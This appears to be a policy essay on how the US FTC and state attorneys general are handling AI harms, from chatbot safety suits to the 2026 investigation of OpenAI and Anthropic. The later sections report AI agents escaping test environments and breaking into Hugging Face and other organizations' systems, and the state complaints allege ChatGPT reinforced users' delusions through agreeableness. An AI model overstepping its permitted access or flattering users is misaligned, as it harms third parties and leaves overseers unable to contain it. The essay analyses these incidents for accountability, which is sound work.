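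OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced parental controls or other protections for teenagers by the time the FTC opened its chatbot study. Parents were already suing AI companies over their children's suicides, so it is hard to credit the FTC with those protections.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states coordinated and share counsel, but they filed separate complaints with large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

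The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Florida had already sued the company in June.

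These suits overlap with the FTC's chatbot study, which also concerns the safety of young users and includes OpenAI. But OpenAI must answer the states' accusations in court, while the FTC's study may end with only a report. Many state consumer-protection laws also allow fines for a first violation, which Section 5 generally does not. The sums could be large. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

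The states have not yet proved their claims, so the FTC's caution may turn out to be justified. Party politics is unlikely to explain the difference, because seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and Republicans also run the FTC.

### Explanations for the shortfalls

A shortage of staff and money could explain why the FTC brings few AI cases and takes years to bring them, but it poorly explains the limits of the agency's orders. Requiring audits of DoNotPay, for example, would have cost the company far more than the FTC.

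Weak penalties explain more of the shortfall, but mainly for companies that made misleading claims about real products. In the business-opportunity cases, the FTC could often rely on rules that let it seek repayment. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) against Ascend cites the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers of business opportunities to make certain disclosures. But the defendants could not pay. They had to give up their bank accounts and the proceeds from two properties, and the order suspended the rest of the judgment for the two owners, who owe the full amount if they lied about their finances. Stronger penalties would not recover money that a scheme's operators have already spent.

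The FTC did not charge DoNotPay or Workado under such a rule, so it had less leverage over them. In these cases, the limits on first-time fines and refunds probably did reduce what it could obtain.

The agency's priorities also changed under Ferguson. According to Skadden, the FTC has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do, but still acts when they lie about it. The AI Action Plan and the Rytr reversal fit this account.

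In fraud and false-claims cases, however, the change of chair made little difference. All five commissioners voted for the DoNotPay case and the three store cases in 2024. Under Ferguson, the FTC settled the store cases, made the Workado order final and sued Air AI. Any criticism that these cases were too small or recovered too little therefore applies to both chairs.

The removal of the Democratic commissioners matters more for contested cases. President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in March 2025. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes the termination letters, which called their continued service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities." At the time, the FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

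On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) says the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. The president can now remove them at will. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026), the FTC Act allows no party more than three of the five seats. But that limit does not require the president to appoint anyone from the other party.

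The firings may have decided the Rytr reversal, though they cannot explain weaknesses in the record before March 2025. Slaughter and Bedoya had voted for the original complaint. If they had still been on the commission in December 2025 and had not changed their minds, the vote would have been 2-2 and the order would have survived, unless Trump had filled the fifth seat. Commissioners must now also consider that a president who dislikes a case against an AI company may fire those who vote for it.

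## Can consumer-protection law deal with the risks of the most advanced AI?

The products in most of the FTC's past AI cases could mislead people or waste their money. Frontier AI raises further worries, partly because companies now build AI agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The nonprofit AI evaluator METR studies whether the developers of these agents are "on track to lose control of them." According to CBS News, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported incidents in which their agents escaped a testing environment and carried out cyberattacks.

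### Why safety advocates want more than the FTC Act

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still in-house, for instance if thieves steal it or an employee misuses it. The FTC can learn about a bad product from customers' complaints and advertising, but a model that only a company's own staff use may produce neither.

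Khan called for a new statute in an October 2026 interview, saying "Congress needs to legislate," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She compared AI with railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, which Congress chose to govern as transformative but dangerous technologies. A drug company must persuade a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and a nuclear plant needs a license. Section 5 sets no comparable standard for training or releasing an AI model. The FTC could ask a court to block a particular release, but only if it had reason to believe the release would break the law.

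The FTC can act against likely injury, but its AI cases have concerned products that companies were already selling or using on the public.

### Ferguson's case for existing law

Ferguson said at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026 that this was not the time for new AI laws, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. He would consider new powers only after product-liability and consumer-protection law had proved insufficient. Until then, the FTC would enforce the laws it has.

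He also objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way for companies to escape blame. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology takes a similar view in its lawsuit over one of OpenAI's incidents, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

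Ferguson's comparison does not cover the hard case, in which an agent does something nobody told it to do. But the FTC does not need the comparison, because a practice can be unfair under Section 5 whether or not the company intended the harm. This gives Section 5 an advantage over hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally.

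Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now face a de facto federal standard and will need detailed logs of who authorized each task and what limits applied. That probably goes too far, because a chair's remark at an event is not legally binding. Still, a company without such logs may struggle to answer the FTC's questions.

### The 2026 investigation

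The FTC is now testing Ferguson's position. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken the FTC Act. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents emerged.

Officials have given conflicting accounts of when the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic began. According to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), a senior FTC official told the New York Post that Ferguson had opened it "a few weeks ago", but also that it predated OpenAI's most serious incident. OpenAI had disclosed that incident in July, about ten weeks earlier. An FTC spokesperson said only that the investigation began in the summer. If it did predate the incident,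 the agency was looking into frontier AI before the public knew of serious harm, which would weaken the complaint that the agency merely reacts.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Information on incidents and safeguards would help the FTC build an unfairness case, and the marketing materials and privacy policies would help it build a deception case. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

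On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have charged any company in the investigation.

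Constantin reports that the investigation also covers METR and that the FTC planned to request information from it. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may hold relevant information, including a nonprofit it could not sue under Section 5, so METR's inclusion does not necessarily mean that the agency suspects it of breaking the law. METR helps developers evaluate models and investigate incidents, so it may well have useful evidence. The risk is that developers will tell outside evaluators less if they expect the FTC to obtain the evaluators' files.

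*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also faced attacks for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on AI safety. An agency investigating safety tests has an obvious reason to consult people who run them, so these attacks alone do not suggest a political motive for contacting METR.

Khan said that people should take reports of investigations by this administration with "a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that President Trump alone decides what the FTC does. The compulsory demands came after her interview and show that the investigation is more than a press statement, but her concern about who will decide its outcome remains. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force, so he helps shape the administration's AI policy while leading an investigation of individual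 companies.

### Was the Hugging Face breach unfair?

The clearest test for Section 5 is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Constantin, more than 1,000 agents took part. They also got into an account at another online service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

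The FTC would first have to say which practice was unfair. Testing models' hacking ability without reliable containment, and continuing after a warning, is a better candidate than "building dangerous AI," which would be too vague.

**Substantial injury** is the hardest element for the FTC to prove. Hugging Face presumably had to spend time and money on repairs after the break-in, but Section 5 protects consumers, and Hugging Face is a company investors valued at $4.5 billion in 2023. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers in fraud cases, but a court might not extend that to a company of this size. The agency would do better to show harm to the people who use Hugging Face, such as stolen private data, tampered files or long interruptions. It could add up small losses across many users. It could also argue that continuing the tests was likely to cause injury, whatever happened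 in this case.

**Reasonable avoidance.** Hugging Face's users did not know that OpenAI was running the test, so they could not have protected themselves from it. Even if Hugging Face should have secured its systems better, as OpenAI might argue, ordinary users could not have fixed those systems.

OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This is a good reason to test such models, but it does little to justify testing them without adequate containment. The FTC would need to compare the harm with the burden of isolating the test better or stopping it in June. Unless proper isolation would have made the test useless, that comparison probably favors the FTC.

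Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI for helping to investigate and repair the damage. His praise might persuade the FTC to accept a milder settlement, but it would not make the original practice lawful. Khan thinks companies were "very much on notice" that their systems could behave this way. The June alert partly supports her view, though the FTC would still need to establish what information the alert gave the staff who saw it.

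### How far courts have let unfairness reach

The FTC's data-security cases are the closest precedents. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained payment-card details for more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The agency sued Wyndham for failing to protect the data adequately. Wyndham replied that it was itself a victim.

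In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that poor security can be an unfair practice even if the FTC has not first written a specific cybersecurity rule. The court also held that criminals' involvement does not excuse a company from harm it could have foreseen. OpenAI would have a weaker excuse than Wyndham because the intruders were its own agents.

The agency did worse against LabMD, a small medical-testing company. A file with the personal details of about 9,300 people became available on a file-sharing network after someone installed the network's software on a company computer. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not shown that harm was likely. The commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data-security program.

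In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out the FTC's order. It assumed that LabMD's lax security was unfair, but objected that the order forbade no specific act and instead told the company to overhaul its security to meet a standard of reasonableness. A court could not enforce that without inventing the details itself. An order telling OpenAI to maintain "reasonable containment" could fail for the same reason. The FTC could instead forbid the company from testing hacking ability on machines connected to the internet, or require it to stop a test after certain alerts.

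To impose such detailed duties, the FTC must know what good practice is, but AI safety methods change quickly. A requirement that is sensible in 2026 may be useless or harmful a few years later, yet FTC orders often last 20 years unless the agency reopens them.

The LabMD litigation also exposed a problem with using consumer-protection law against unlikely catastrophes. In an earlier ruling that paused the FTC's order, the appeals court doubted that "likely" injury could include injury with a low probability. Most people would consider a 1 in 1,000 chance that a test disables hospitals across a country intolerable, but would not call the injury likely. The *Wyndham* court did weigh both the probability and the size of the expected harm, which helps the FTC. But that case involved breaches that had already happened, and a court might not accept the same reasoning for a kind of disaster that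 has never occurred.

### Is this consistent with Ferguson's view of Rytr?

A case over Hugging Face would fit Ferguson's standard in Rytr fairly well. He objected to blaming a tool's maker for what customers might do with it, unless the maker knew or had reason to know of their plans. OpenAI ran these agents itself, so the harm did not come through a customer. The commissioners also set aside the Rytr order partly because the complaint showed too little injury, whereas this case involves an actual breach. Even if Ferguson required knowledge, the FTC could cite the June alert.

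Ferguson's standard would make other frontier cases much harder. If a customer used a released model to attack a hospital, the FTC would have to show that the developer knew or had reason to know what the customer intended. The developer's safety tests might show that the model could help hackers. But the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch* knew much more than that some customers could misuse its product. It knew that one particular business partner was already deceiving buyers. If general knowledge of possible misuse were enough, Ferguson would have trouble explaining why Rytr's records of mass-produced reviews were not sufficient.

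The FTC would also struggle to act against a dangerous model that had not yet hurt anyone. Zweifel-Keegan describes Ferguson as skeptical of using consumer-protection law on advanced AI before it has demonstrably caused harm. That skepticism protects companies from speculative charges, but it also leaves the FTC badly placed to prevent the first occurrence of a new kind of disaster.

### Can the FTC enforce safety promises?

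A deception case may be easier for the FTC, because the agency would not have to prove injury. AI companies publish a great deal about safety, including system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits, and policies on dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) treats these voluntary statements as potential evidence under consumer-protection law.

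Brinsa's main example also shows a limit of this approach. During tests, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But an error had left the test machines online, and Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. The statement was false, but Anthropic made it to an AI model, so no consumer relied on it. The FTC would need a public claim, such as an assurance to customers that the company isolates its tests from the internet.

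The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. It presumes that express claims do, but a company could reply that people choose a chatbot for its answers or price and never read a system card. The agency would have a stronger argument about business customers who give AI agents access to their computers. The claim must be specific enough to prove false, such as "we stop every test after a security alert," which is easy to check against a company's records. "We take safety seriously" is too vague.

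Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among those who signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, a voluntary set of safety commitments. Trump described it as "morally" binding, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce it if companies break their promises.

The Privacy Shield program is a precedent for this. It allowed US companies to receive personal data from Europe if they publicly promised to follow certain privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC treated false claims of compliance as deception. A voluntary promise can therefore have legal force once a company advertises that it is keeping it. However, Privacy Shield companies made their promises in published privacy policies, and a signature at a White House event is less clearly a claim to consumers. The FTC would have a stronger case if a company cited the accord in its marketing or told customers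 that it complied.

Even perfect enforcement might change little because, according to Walker, the rules in the accord resemble what the companies were already doing. A company can also weaken or withdraw a promise, and the FTC then has nothing to enforce unless customers still rely on the old one. Khan dismissed the accord and called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure."

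### Does Congress need to act?

Ferguson suspects that large AI companies want regulation for selfish reasons. He said they were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller rivals from catching up, Walker reports. He also doubted they were sincere in asking for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

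The concern about competition is reasonable, because a large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over far more customers than a start-up can. Delangue, whose company depends on developers sharing their work, says safety will come from openness and "broad access to AI for every defender", which a strict licensing system could restrict.

A rule may still be necessary even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. Khan, who spent years challenging large technology companies at the FTC, also wants legislation. Congress could reduce the burden on smaller rivals by applying the strictest duties only to the largest developers. California took roughly this approach in SB 53, a 2025 law that required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Section 5 imposes none of these duties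 on a company that has not promised to carry them out.

Ferguson's plan to wait until existing law proves insufficient is sensible for harms that the FTC can notice early and courts can remedy. It is much riskier for harms that could be sudden and irreversible, because the first proof that the law is insufficient might be a disaster. Congress could require incident reports and basic safety tests now without deciding how to regulate every AI product, while the FTC continues to pursue false claims and unfair practices.
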